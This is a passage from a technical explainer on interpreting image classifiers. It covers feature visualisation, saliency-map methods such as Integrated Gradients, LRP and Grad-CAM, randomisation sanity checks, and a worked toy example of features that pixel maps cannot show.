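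This slows the formation of fine patterns, but Olah and colleagues found that they still form when the gradient consistently pushes towards them. The team couldn't tell whether the parametrisation only speeds up the search or also changes the result it reaches, because the images were still improving after very long runs.

Without the scale factor, a Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates, and plain gradient ascent takes the same steps as it would on pixels. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the parametrisation with suppressing noise, but the algorithm they write out has no scale factor. In that form, their smoother pictures would have to come from the starting image or from the random shifts, scalings and rotations they also use.

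**A small pattern-generating network** is a stronger constraint. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) uses a network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The procedure passes the gradient back through the classifier and the image to this network, then adjusts the network's weights. Each weight affects the whole image, so neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Broad shapes appear first, and fine detail appears later or not at all.

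The pictures look like paintings made with beams of light, but much of this look comes from the generator. Deeper generators give finer detail, and the activation function (the rule that turns a unit's summed input into its output) also affects the result. To find out which style a classifier scores highest, one would have to separate the classifier's effect on the image from the generator's. This is harder with generative models trained on photographs, such as diffusion models, because they can add realistic details of their own.

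Researchers often combine priors. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several that together produced clearer images than earlier versions of the method. *Feature Visualization* combines random transformations with scaled Fourier coefficients to make its images.

### DeepDream

The best-known pictures of this kind don't show a class at all. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, started from an ordinary photograph, picked a layer of the network and amplified whatever that layer already responded to. The published code became known as DeepDream. Its objective is the sum of the squared responses $a_i$ in the layer, and the gradient of this sum is

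$$2 \sum_i a_i \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial I}.$$

Each unit's influence on the next step is proportional to its current response. If a cloud slightly activates a bird detector, the step makes the cloud more bird-like, so the detector responds more strongly. After many steps, a detailed bird appears in the sky.

In DeepDream, lower layers produced brush-like strokes and simple ornaments, and higher layers produced whole animals and buildings. This suggests that non-semantic patterns dominate the early layers, but it doesn't show how much they affect the final class score. The result also depended on the photograph. Towers grew from horizons, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. According to Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), DeepDream showed only what is "interesting to the network", whereas later work with the same techniques could show what individual neurons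 do.

### What pictures of a class contain

Mordvintsev and colleagues also synthesised pictures of particular classes. Starting from random noise, they got a recognisable banana once they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated. Their pictures of dumbbells all included a muscular arm, and they suggest the network's training pictures may never have included a dumbbell without someone lifting it.

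A test of suspected features could easily miss something like the arm. The arm was also easy to name because it is an object. The picture shows only that an arm raises the dumbbell score. Measuring how much the network relies on arms would require running it on photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor, and the post reports no such test.

Zhu and Cangelosi applied class-score maximisation to three CNNs (MobileNet, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2) and a vision transformer. The images for "ladybird" showed red and black spots in all four models. Those for "monarch butterfly" showed orange and black wings, and those for "pineapple" showed clusters of yellow-green shapes. The transformer's images were more diffuse, without clear boundaries. Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that the class outputs represent the overall structure of objects, beyond local texture.

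Their own descriptions don't settle this. Spots, wing markings and pineapple skin are surface patterns, but these three classes have unusually distinctive ones. MobileNet's images repeated a small motif many times, which Zhu and Cangelosi take as a sign that the network relies strongly on local features.

However, copies can also result from the objective. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* explains this for maximising a whole channel, where the objective is the sum of the channel's responses at every position. Each extra copy of the motif increases the sum, so the picture fills with copies. Many CNNs average their last feature maps over the image before computing the class scores, so maximising a class score should also produce copies. A network that recognised only complete ladybirds would give a higher class score to an image of twenty than to an image of one. We therefore can't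 tell from repetition in the picture whether the network treats the motif as an object or as a texture.

People may also read too much into the pictures. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) cites earlier findings that synthetic images explain little more than natural examples do, and that CNNs process the two kinds of image differently.

### Texture made visible

Still, among the non-semantic features, synthesis has worked best on texture. One of the clearest cases is a unit in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, a CNN trained on ImageNet. Olah and colleagues saw eyes and downward-curving edges in the unit's usual picture, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads.

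They then synthesised several pictures at once and added a term that made them differ from one another in style. The term compares the pictures' Gram matrices, which Gatys and colleagues used to describe texture. If $G_a$ is the matrix of picture $a$, written as one long list, the term is

$$-\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{G_a \cdot G_b}{\lVert G_a \rVert \, \lVert G_b \rVert}.$$

Maximising it together with the unit's response makes the pictures differ more from each other while keeping the unit active. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all had fur. Olah and colleagues checked the idea that the unit responds to fur against the photographs that activated it, and found it broadly correct. One photograph showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur, which would be unexpected if the unit detected dogs' heads.

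In this case, synthesis let people name a texture and make a prediction that held up. But the example covers only one unit in the middle of a network, and it comes from an article written to demonstrate the technique. The term can also introduce unrelated details, such as a stray eye, because adding them is an easy way to make two pictures differ.

*Every Filter Extracts a Specific Texture in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) makes a much broader claim about VGG-19. Xia, Zhu and colleagues took the network's responses to a photograph at some layer, moved the total response at each position into one chosen channel and set all the others to zero. They then used gradients to search for an image that would produce these altered responses. The search changes the pixels in the same way as class-score maximisation, but it matches a target instead of maximising a score.

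Each channel produced its own texture. A given channel produced the same colours and local structure from photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and the Tübingen riverfront, so the texture came from the filter. The patterns were plain with few colours in early layers and became more colourful and intricate in later ones.

The published pictures cover 25 of the network's 5,504 filters, and Xia and colleagues compared them by eye. The method also favours their conclusion, because it requires the chosen channel to respond wherever anything in the photograph caused a response, which is nearly everywhere. A channel that detected eyes would presumably produce a sheet of eyes, which would also look like a texture.

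A second experiment is more informative about style. Xia and colleagues kept the layout of a photograph but matched each channel's total response to that of a painting. The results resembled the painting's style for four paintings, though this was again judged only by eye. These totals are a much simpler description than a Gram matrix because they leave out which channels respond together. A layer with 512 channels has 512 totals, while its Gram matrix has 131,328 distinct entries.

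VGG may be unusually well suited to such experiments. Cadena (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, found far less phase invariance in the early and middle layers of ResNet-50 than in those of VGG. A phase-invariant unit responds to a striped pattern wherever the light and dark bands fall, as one would expect of a texture detector.

Style transfer also used to work poorly with networks other than VGG. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* offers evidence that the optimisation was at fault, contrary to the explanation that these networks discard style information that VGG retains. Optimising scaled Fourier coefficients instead of pixels, and applying random transformations, gave attractive results with a network that had previously failed. That network had therefore contained usable information about style. So if a synthesised picture shows no particular style or texture, the optimisation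 may be the cause.

### Pictures of tissue

Pathologists have names for many textures, so tissue slides are a good place to test whether experts can interpret class pictures. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) used UNI, a vision transformer pre-trained on pathology images. They left its weights unchanged and trained one linear layer on top to produce class scores.

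One version of the classifier sorted patches of bowel tissue into nine classes, such as fat, muscle and tumour, with 92% accuracy. Another distinguished eleven types of cancer with 86% accuracy. For each class, the team started from random images in Fourier form and maximised the class score for 8,192 steps. Four pathologists, one board-certified, then labelled real patches and synthesised pictures, and could mark a picture as uncertain.

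Agreement among the pathologists on bowel tissue was 0.75 for real patches and 0.31 for the synthesised pictures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some classes, including normal bowel lining, remained easy to recognise. The pictures for fat showed large empty spaces with thin walls, those for lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) showed densely packed small nuclei, and those for tumour showed crowded, irregular glands. The pathologists often disagreed over smooth muscle and the connective tissue around tumours, which both stain pink and contain long, thin cells.

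The team also made pictures by grouping real patches by the responses they caused in a middle layer, averaging the responses within each group and synthesising an image to match each average. Agreement on these pictures was 0.58 for bowel tissue. Comparing them with the class-score pictures doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the two sets also came from different layers. Matching typical responses may work better than maximising a class score, since the maximum may lie far from any real tissue.

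Recognition was much worse for the eleven cancers. The pathologists often labelled pictures of breast cancer as kidney cancer, and pictures of lymphoma as sarcoma. Pictures of colon, lung and prostate cancers all contained similar glands. Gustav and colleagues attribute the worse recognition to similarity between the cancers themselves, because pathologists also agreed less on the real patches in this task.

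That explanation is incomplete, since the classifier tells these cancers apart with 86% accuracy. It must use differences that the pathologists couldn't reliably see in the pictures. These could be subtle features of the cells or differences in staining, because the team standardised the colours of the bowel images but not those of the cancer images. The study can't distinguish between the two. It measured whether experts agree on what a picture shows, but did not test whether the visible features determine the score.

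## How do saliency maps assign importance to pixels, and what do they show?

A saliency map starts from a given image, such as an X-ray that a classifier labelled as cancer, and assigns each pixel a number for its importance to a class score. A picture made by class-score maximisation can't explain that label because it isn't tied to any particular image. Importance can mean several things, and some of the clearest-looking saliency maps depend very little on what the classifier has learned.

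### The plain gradient map

The simplest saliency map is computed from the input gradient $w$, whose entries are the weights in the linear approximation of the class score around the given photograph. If one pixel value has a weight of 0.02 and another has 0.001, the first needs only a twentieth of the change to alter the score by the same amount. Simonyan and colleagues treated the pixels that need to change least as the most important. They expected those pixels to lie on the object, although the formula doesn't require it.

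A colour pixel has three entries in $w$, and a map needs one number. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value across the red, green and blue channels:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k \in \{R, G, B\}} |w_{ijk}|.$$

This step discards the sign and the channel. Suppose the gradient at one pixel is (0.02, 0.02, 0.02), so the score rises when the pixel gets brighter. At a second pixel it is (−0.02, −0.02, −0.02), so the score rises when the pixel gets darker. At a third it is (0.02, −0.02, 0), so the score rises when the colour shifts from green to red. All three pixels get the value 0.02 in the map. A viewer can't tell from the map whether the classifier responds to hue or to brightness, even though the gradient distinguishes them.

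Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that dropping the gradient's sign by taking absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, although both are equally good evidence for a ball. But the sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the standard dataset.

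### Sensitivity and contribution

A pixel can be important even if changing it slightly does nothing. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

ReLU, the most common activation function, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network built from ReLUs has a single input $x$, and its output $f$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. The gradient at $x = 2$ is 0 because the function has saturated, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. A classifier might saturate in the same way if a few stripes were enough for a confident zebra prediction, so that altering the stripes slightly made no difference to the score.

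One alternative is to multiply the gradient by the input:

$$E_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

In a linear classifier, $w_i x_i$ is exactly what pixel value $i$ adds to the score. In the saturated example, the product is 2 times 0, so multiplying the gradient by the pixel value doesn't help. Smilkov and colleagues point out that any pixel value coded as 0 gets an importance of 0. If black is coded as 0, the map of a correctly classified black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Multiplication also copies the photograph's edges into the map, which makes the map look sharper without adding information about the classifier.

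Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with saturation by following the score all the way from a reference image, the baseline $x'$, to the actual image $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

For $f$ with a baseline of 0, the path runs through the points $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions over all pixel values add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations along the path approximate the integral.

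The result depends on the baseline, which for photographs is usually a black image. Black pixels again get no importance, because $x_i - x'_i$ is 0. The result also depends on the path from the baseline to the input. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, and these go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients assigns the entire change to the first input. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which averages over the possible orders of switching on the inputs, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They argued that their method is the only one of its kind with certain desirable properties, but other researchers found counterexamples to these claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the argument with four different sets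 of axioms, but these don't determine which baseline is right for a photograph.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides up the score, but it does so layer by layer, starting from the output. If $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributes to the summed input of unit $j$ in the layer above, and $R_j$ is the share of the score that unit $j$ has received, then the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j.$$

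If a unit has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same down to the pixels. For networks with ReLU units and no constant terms, the basic version gives the same result as gradient times input. Many variants change the rule to get cleaner maps.

### Smoothing, filtering and coarsening

Plain gradient maps usually look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the image. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivative fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to people, and they proposed averaging it over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

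$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_m), \qquad g_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports the best-looking maps when the standard deviation of the added noise, $\sigma$, was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and little change beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. The maps were judged by eye because there was no correct map to compare them with. Researchers separately dispute whether the noise in unsmoothed maps is an artefact or something the classifier uses.

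Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, cleans up the map by changing the backward pass itself. Ordinary backpropagation passes a signal down through a ReLU unit only if the unit was active. An older technique, the deconvolutional network, instead passes the signal only if it is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both. If $R^{l+1}$ is the signal that arrives from above and $f^l$ is the unit's response, the signal that continues is

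$$R^l = \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0] \; \mathbf{1}[f^l > 0] \; R^{l+1}.$$

The result of guided backpropagation is not a derivative. Suppose the score is $2a - 3b$, where $a$ and $b$ are active units that both increase by 1 when a certain pixel value increases by 1. The true derivative is −1, so brightening the pixel lowers the score. Guided backpropagation drops the negative path through $b$ and gives +2.

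Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where the channels respond to larger and more class-specific patterns. It first averages the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ positions in channel $A^k$, then uses these averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

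If two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, a position where they respond with 4 and 1 gets a value of 1.8. A position where they respond with 0 and 5 gets −1, which the ReLU changes to 0. The map for VGG-16 has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a standard input. A channel for fur and a channel for dogs' faces could respond in the same cells, and the map wouldn't show which one raised the score.

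To recover detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map and call the result Guided Grad-CAM. In their example, it shows the stripes, pointed ears and eyes of a "tiger cat".

The table compares what each method measures and gives its result for the saturated function.

| Method | What the number at a pixel estimates | $f$ at $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
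| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change to the pixel | 0 |
| Gradient times input | Contribution to the score if the local weights held everywhere | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | Effect of a tiny change, averaged over noisy copies | below 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | Contribution to the difference in score from a baseline | 1 |
| LRP | Share of the score under a fixed rule for dividing it | depends on the rule |
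| Guided backpropagation | Strength of the positive paths through active units | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | Response, in that region, of channels that raise the score | needs feature maps |

SmoothGrad fails here because noise of 10% to 20% of the range from 0 to 2 almost never pushes $x$ below 1, where the slope is nonzero.

### Finding objects, tags and borders

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether gradient maps can be used to locate objects. They treated the brightest 5% of pixels in the map as examples of the object and the darkest 30% as examples of the background, used a segmentation algorithm to extend these regions by colour, and drew a box around the result. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, 46.4% of the test images had no correct box among the five guesses. The winner's error was 29.9%, but that system was trained on hand-drawn boxes, whereas Simonyan's network was trained only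 on class labels. In a later comparison using VGG-16 on ImageNet's validation images, the error for five guesses was 46.4% with Grad-CAM and 51.5% with the gradient.

These scores measure how well maps highlight objects, which isn't quite the same as how well they highlight what the classifier uses. The colour segmentation can fill in a whole object from a few bright pixels. And if a classifier recognises a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on, a correct map should highlight the leaf, but doing so would lower its score.

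The best-known discovery made with a saliency map used LRP instead of a gradient. It concerned a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that pools statistics of small image patches and is not a neural network. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared this classifier with a neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. The LRP maps for the network highlighted the horse and rider, but those for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. The competition's organisers had collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, and neither they nor the participants had noticed the tags for many years (*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2019).

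Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited pictures to test the suspicion the map had raised, and the results confirmed it. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

A less famous finding from the same work does concern a neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank the LRP maps of all pictures in a class to a common size and had an algorithm group similar ones. For aeroplanes, one group of maps highlighted the image borders. The network needed square inputs, so the team had padded the photographs, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output. People had already looked through maps for all 20 classes without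 spotting this. The algorithm could presumably group the maps easily because the padding appears in the same place in every picture.

Selvaraju and colleagues describe a case in which the map showed which regions mattered but not which feature in them. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search, and it reached only 82% accuracy on new pictures. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hair, which is compatible with many features, but 78% of the doctors in the training set were men and 93% of the nurses were women, which suggests that the network used gender. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy was 90% on a more balanced test set.

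Sensitivity and contribution can also differ in practice. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained networks to play the video game Breakout, in which the player can tunnel through a wall of bricks. Gradient maps were brightest near the ball rather than on it, and never highlighted the tunnel. LRP maps highlighted both the ball and the tunnel. The team suggests that the gradient shows where the ball would have to be to change the output most. The result comes from one game, and members of the team had developed LRP, but the explanation fits what a derivative measures.

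### Maps of randomised networks

A saliency map that highlights a bird's outline may only be reproducing edges in the photograph, rather than showing what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether maps change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones.

In their first test, they replaced the learned weights with random ones. They started at the output layer of Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, and worked down through 17 blocks, computing new maps after each step. They also randomised single layers, and repeated the test on small networks for handwritten digits and clothing. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels so that they no longer matched the images, then trained small networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network performs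 no better than guessing on new images, so a map that explains its decisions should differ from the map of a network trained on the correct labels.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed in any network as its weights became random. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence.

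With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, people could still make out the bird after several blocks were randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar. But when the ranking included signs, its correlation with the original ranking dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, so some of the photograph remains visible even when the gradients are random.

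Adebayo and colleagues explain the outlines with a network small enough to analyse. It slides one 3-by-3 filter over a grey image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l} \, w_{kl},$$

where $a$ is 1 if the unit at that position is active and 0 if it isn't. In one dimension, let the filter weights be 2, −3 and 4. Where the image is uniform, the neighbouring units are either all on, which gives 3 at every pixel, or all off, which gives 0. The value can vary from pixel to pixel only where some neighbours are on and others are off, and this happens where the brightness changes. The map therefore traces edges for almost any filter, including a random one.

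An edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no classifier, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. This makes texture especially hard to interpret, because fur, bark and stripes consist of small edges, and a map that behaves like an edge detector will highlight them whether or not the classifier uses them. The stripes in the Guided Grad-CAM picture of the tiger cat are therefore weak evidence that the network relies on stripes.

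Selvaraju and colleagues had already seen a related problem in 2016, when guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph of both. They showed 43 people maps of photographs that each contained two objects, and asked which object each map was for. The participants answered correctly for 44% of the guided backpropagation maps and 61% of the Guided Grad-CAM maps.

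### What the tests can't rank

The tests have drawn several objections, mostly to their use for ranking methods. One is that comparing absolute values discards the signs of the attributions, which are meaningful in Integrated Gradients. The signs are what changed in its maps, and it passes the tests when they are kept.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that maps of a trained and a random network may agree simply because the photograph contains one object, which puts the edges and the evidence in the same place. The paper instead uses images with two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and one network trained to name each. In this setting, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the model in at least some cases, although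 choosing between two separate objects is an easy test.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. One of the similarity measures contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the two maps in a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure random noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the "method" that produced them gets a nearly perfect score. Noisy gradient maps benefit from the same effect.

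They also argue that a good map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so the lake should be dark in the map both before and after randomisation. Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to stay influential. If two equally large groups of units are given random weights, and one group responds ten times as strongly as the other, then when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, randomising that layer may hardly affect the output. When the team randomised one such layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated, so a map that stayed the same was correct.

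Binder and colleagues support their case with a different test. They replaced the patches that a map rated highest with blurred copies and measured how fast the classifier's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, nearly the reverse of the ranking under randomisation. But blurring a flat area does nothing, while blurring an edge or a furry surface changes it a lot, so a plain edge detector might do well on this test too. Blurring also preserves the average colour, so a map that correctly marked a region for its hue would get little credit. (Several of the researchers had also helped to develop LRP.)

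They still accept that an explanation should change when the model does, but they want researchers to use randomisation only as a pass-or-fail test.

### Current use

Recent work mostly follows this advice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats both tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses weight randomisation as a routine check on a new classifier's maps. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the objections and keeps the test as one of several diagnostics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to other ways of studying networks. It recommends comparing any finding with the result of the same analysis on a randomised network, and rejecting the finding if the two are similar, but it calls passing this comparison a low bar.

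Results for a given method also vary with the setting. Integrated Gradients did fairly well in *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which randomised all the weights of a weather-forecasting network at once. SmoothGrad changed substantially in the 2018 label test, but *FedXCrop* (2026) reports a partial failure for a classifier of crop diseases. Using 40 pictures of apple leaves, it gives the rank correlation between the original map and the map after randomisation from the top down:

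| Randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| And the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| And the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that low-level image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map, independently of what the classifier learned. The table is at least as consistent with another reading, in which the map shows which details of a leaf the network detects but much less about which of them it uses to name the disease. Randomising four more blocks cut the correlation from 0.81 to 0.32 while the images stayed the same, so the map must have depended heavily on the learned weights in those blocks. The similarity also lasted as long as the feature layers were intact, as Binder and colleagues would predict.

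## Why can a picture made of pixels miss a feature that the classifier uses?

A saliency map can pass every randomisation test and still not show which property of the image raised the score. One reason is that saliency maps and synthesised images are both grids of pixels, which can't show some features. The steps that make the picture readable remove others. A toy classifier, small enough to work out by hand, shows how this happens.

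### A ring of eight pixels

This example is constructed for illustration. The image is a ring of eight grey pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), with pixel 8 next to pixel 1. The classifier's score for "textured" is the sum of squared differences between neighbours:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{8} (x_{i+1} - x_i)^2, \qquad x_9 = x_1.$$

If the pixels alternate between 0 and 1, all eight squared differences are 1 and $S$ is 8, the highest possible value. The derivative at pixel $i$ is

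$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = 4x_i - 2x_{i-1} - 2x_{i+1},$$

which is +4 at every white pixel and −4 at every black one. A saliency map of absolute values is therefore the same everywhere.

Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the input. If the baseline is mid-grey, every pixel gets a score of 1. If it is black, the white pixels get 2 and the black pixels get 0. Both maps add up to 8, as they should. But the second makes the black pixels look irrelevant, even though there would be no stripes without them.

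*Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models* (2019) reports something similar for trained networks. A square was added to pictures of faces, and maps were computed for the concept "square". The maps showed a blue square clearly but failed to highlight a black one, although the black square also significantly raised the network's measure of the concept. These maps came from guided backpropagation and a related method, so the cause may differ from the one in the ring.

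### Where and what

Compare $S$ with a second score that measures only brightness, $T = 2\sum_i x_i$. It ignores texture completely.

| For the alternating ring | Texture score $S$ | Brightness score $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 8 | 8 |
| Absolute gradient | 4 everywhere | 2 everywhere |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | white 2, black 0 | white 2, black 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, mid-grey baseline | 1 everywhere | white 1, black −1 |
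| Score after moving all white pixels to one side | 2 | 8 |

With a black baseline, the two classifiers get exactly the same map, even though they respond differently when the pixels change places. With the mid-grey baseline, the two maps differ only if they keep their signs, and a viewer would still have to know how to interpret those signs.

*Feature Visualization* distinguishes attribution, which finds the part of an image responsible for a response, from synthesis, which shows what features the network detects. *Explaining in Style* adds that a heat map can show which area to change but not how to change it. If a classifier uses the size of an animal's eyes, a map that highlights the eyes doesn't show whether larger eyes would raise or lower the score.

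A texture is a relation between pixels, but a map has only one number per pixel. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that Integrated Gradients doesn't address interactions between input features. In the ring, these interactions distinguish $S$ from a score that treats each pixel separately.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) tries to show both where a feature is in an image and what the feature is. In its main example, a photograph of an iguana raises several class scores in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Saliency maps only mark regions for each score, and pictures synthesised from noise are hard to relate to the iguana. The method therefore starts from the photograph and changes it to raise one class score, with a penalty that keeps an earlier layer's responses close to their original values.

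The result can also mislead, because raising the "school bus" score makes the iguana look more like a bus even though the network had found nothing bus-like in the photograph. An image that already shows the feature as strongly as possible, such as the alternating ring, doesn't change at all, because no change could raise $S$ further. *Feature Accentuation* deals with this by using a saliency map to decide which changes to display, so it still needs a map that locates the feature correctly.

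### Features spread over the whole image

The uniform map of the alternating ring is correct. Switching any one pixel between black and white lowers $S$ from 8 to 6, so all the pixels are equally important. But a viewer who expects a highlighted region sees nothing to interpret.

Display software typically makes this worse by scaling each map by its own range of values. If the ring alternates between 0.45 and 0.55 instead of 0 and 1, the texture score drops from 8 to 0.08 and the gradient from ±4 to ±0.4. But dividing each map of absolute values by its largest entry makes the two maps identical.

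*Feature Accentuation* describes the same problem with a photograph full of bananas. Scaling each map separately can weaken the highlight on a feature that covers most of the picture, and it can amplify trivial values in a picture that lacks the feature. The paper instead scales every map against values collected from many photographs, so an entire map can be bright or dark. In the ring, this would distinguish strong stripes from faint ones, but not texture from brightness.

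The user study by Alqaraawi and colleagues suggests that maps lead people to look for the kinds of features a map can highlight. The researchers sorted the features that participants named into those a map could highlight, such as legs or an outline, and general attributes such as colour, contrast and image quality. The first group made up 83.9% of the answers from people who saw maps and 54.6% from those who didn't. For horses, people mentioned colour and background more often when they had no maps.

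Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that maps draw attention away from general properties that also affect the output. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much the network relied on colour or contrast. People without maps may have been guessing.

### Features that are absent

Suppose the toy classifier also has a score for "blurred", $B = 8 - S$. A uniform grey ring gets the highest possible score, 8. The gradient of $B$ for this image is zero at every pixel, so the map is blank.

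Integrated Gradients doesn't help if the baseline is black or mid-grey, because $B$ is already 8 for any uniform ring, so there is no difference to divide among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the baseline's score is close to zero, and a black image fails this check for "blurred". The alternating ring passes, but using it as the baseline gives every pixel of the grey ring a value of 1, so the map is no longer blank but still doesn't single out any pixel.

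Real photographs are never perfectly flat. If half the ring is 0.5 and the other half is 0.6, $B$ is 7.98 and the gradient is nonzero only at the four pixels next to the two faint edges. After scaling, these four pixels are fully bright, so the map of a "blurred" decision would highlight the faint edges, the only evidence against blur.

In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study absent features more generally. They say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the unit's response. A network can implement this with a negative weight on a detector for the concept, plus some other input that keeps the unit active when the concept is missing.

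One test used a small CNN trained to tell images that contain a green pixel from images that don't. Images in both classes contained 8 to 12 pixels of other colours, so those pixels carried no information about the class. For the "no green pixel" score, Integrated Gradients highlighted the pixels of other colours. These do raise the score, but the map did not show that green mattered.

Their remedy is to compute the map for the same score on an image that contains a green pixel, which then gets a negative value. For synthesis, the equivalent is to minimise the score instead of maximising it. Both remedies also work on the ring. Minimising $B$ produces the alternating pattern, and Integrated Gradients for $B$ on the alternating ring, with a mid-grey baseline, gives −1 at every pixel. These results show that texture lowers the score for "blurred", but a map of a feature that covers the whole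 image is still uniform.

Hesse and colleagues also write that attribution methods, by construction, highlight only features that are present in the image, which is too strong for the plain gradient. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the same for every image, so a negative weight on a watermark's pixels appears in the map whether or not the image contains the watermark. The claim fits better when a ReLU unit detects the watermark, because an inactive unit passes back no gradient. It also fits Integrated Gradients when an image without the watermark matches the baseline at the watermark's pixels.

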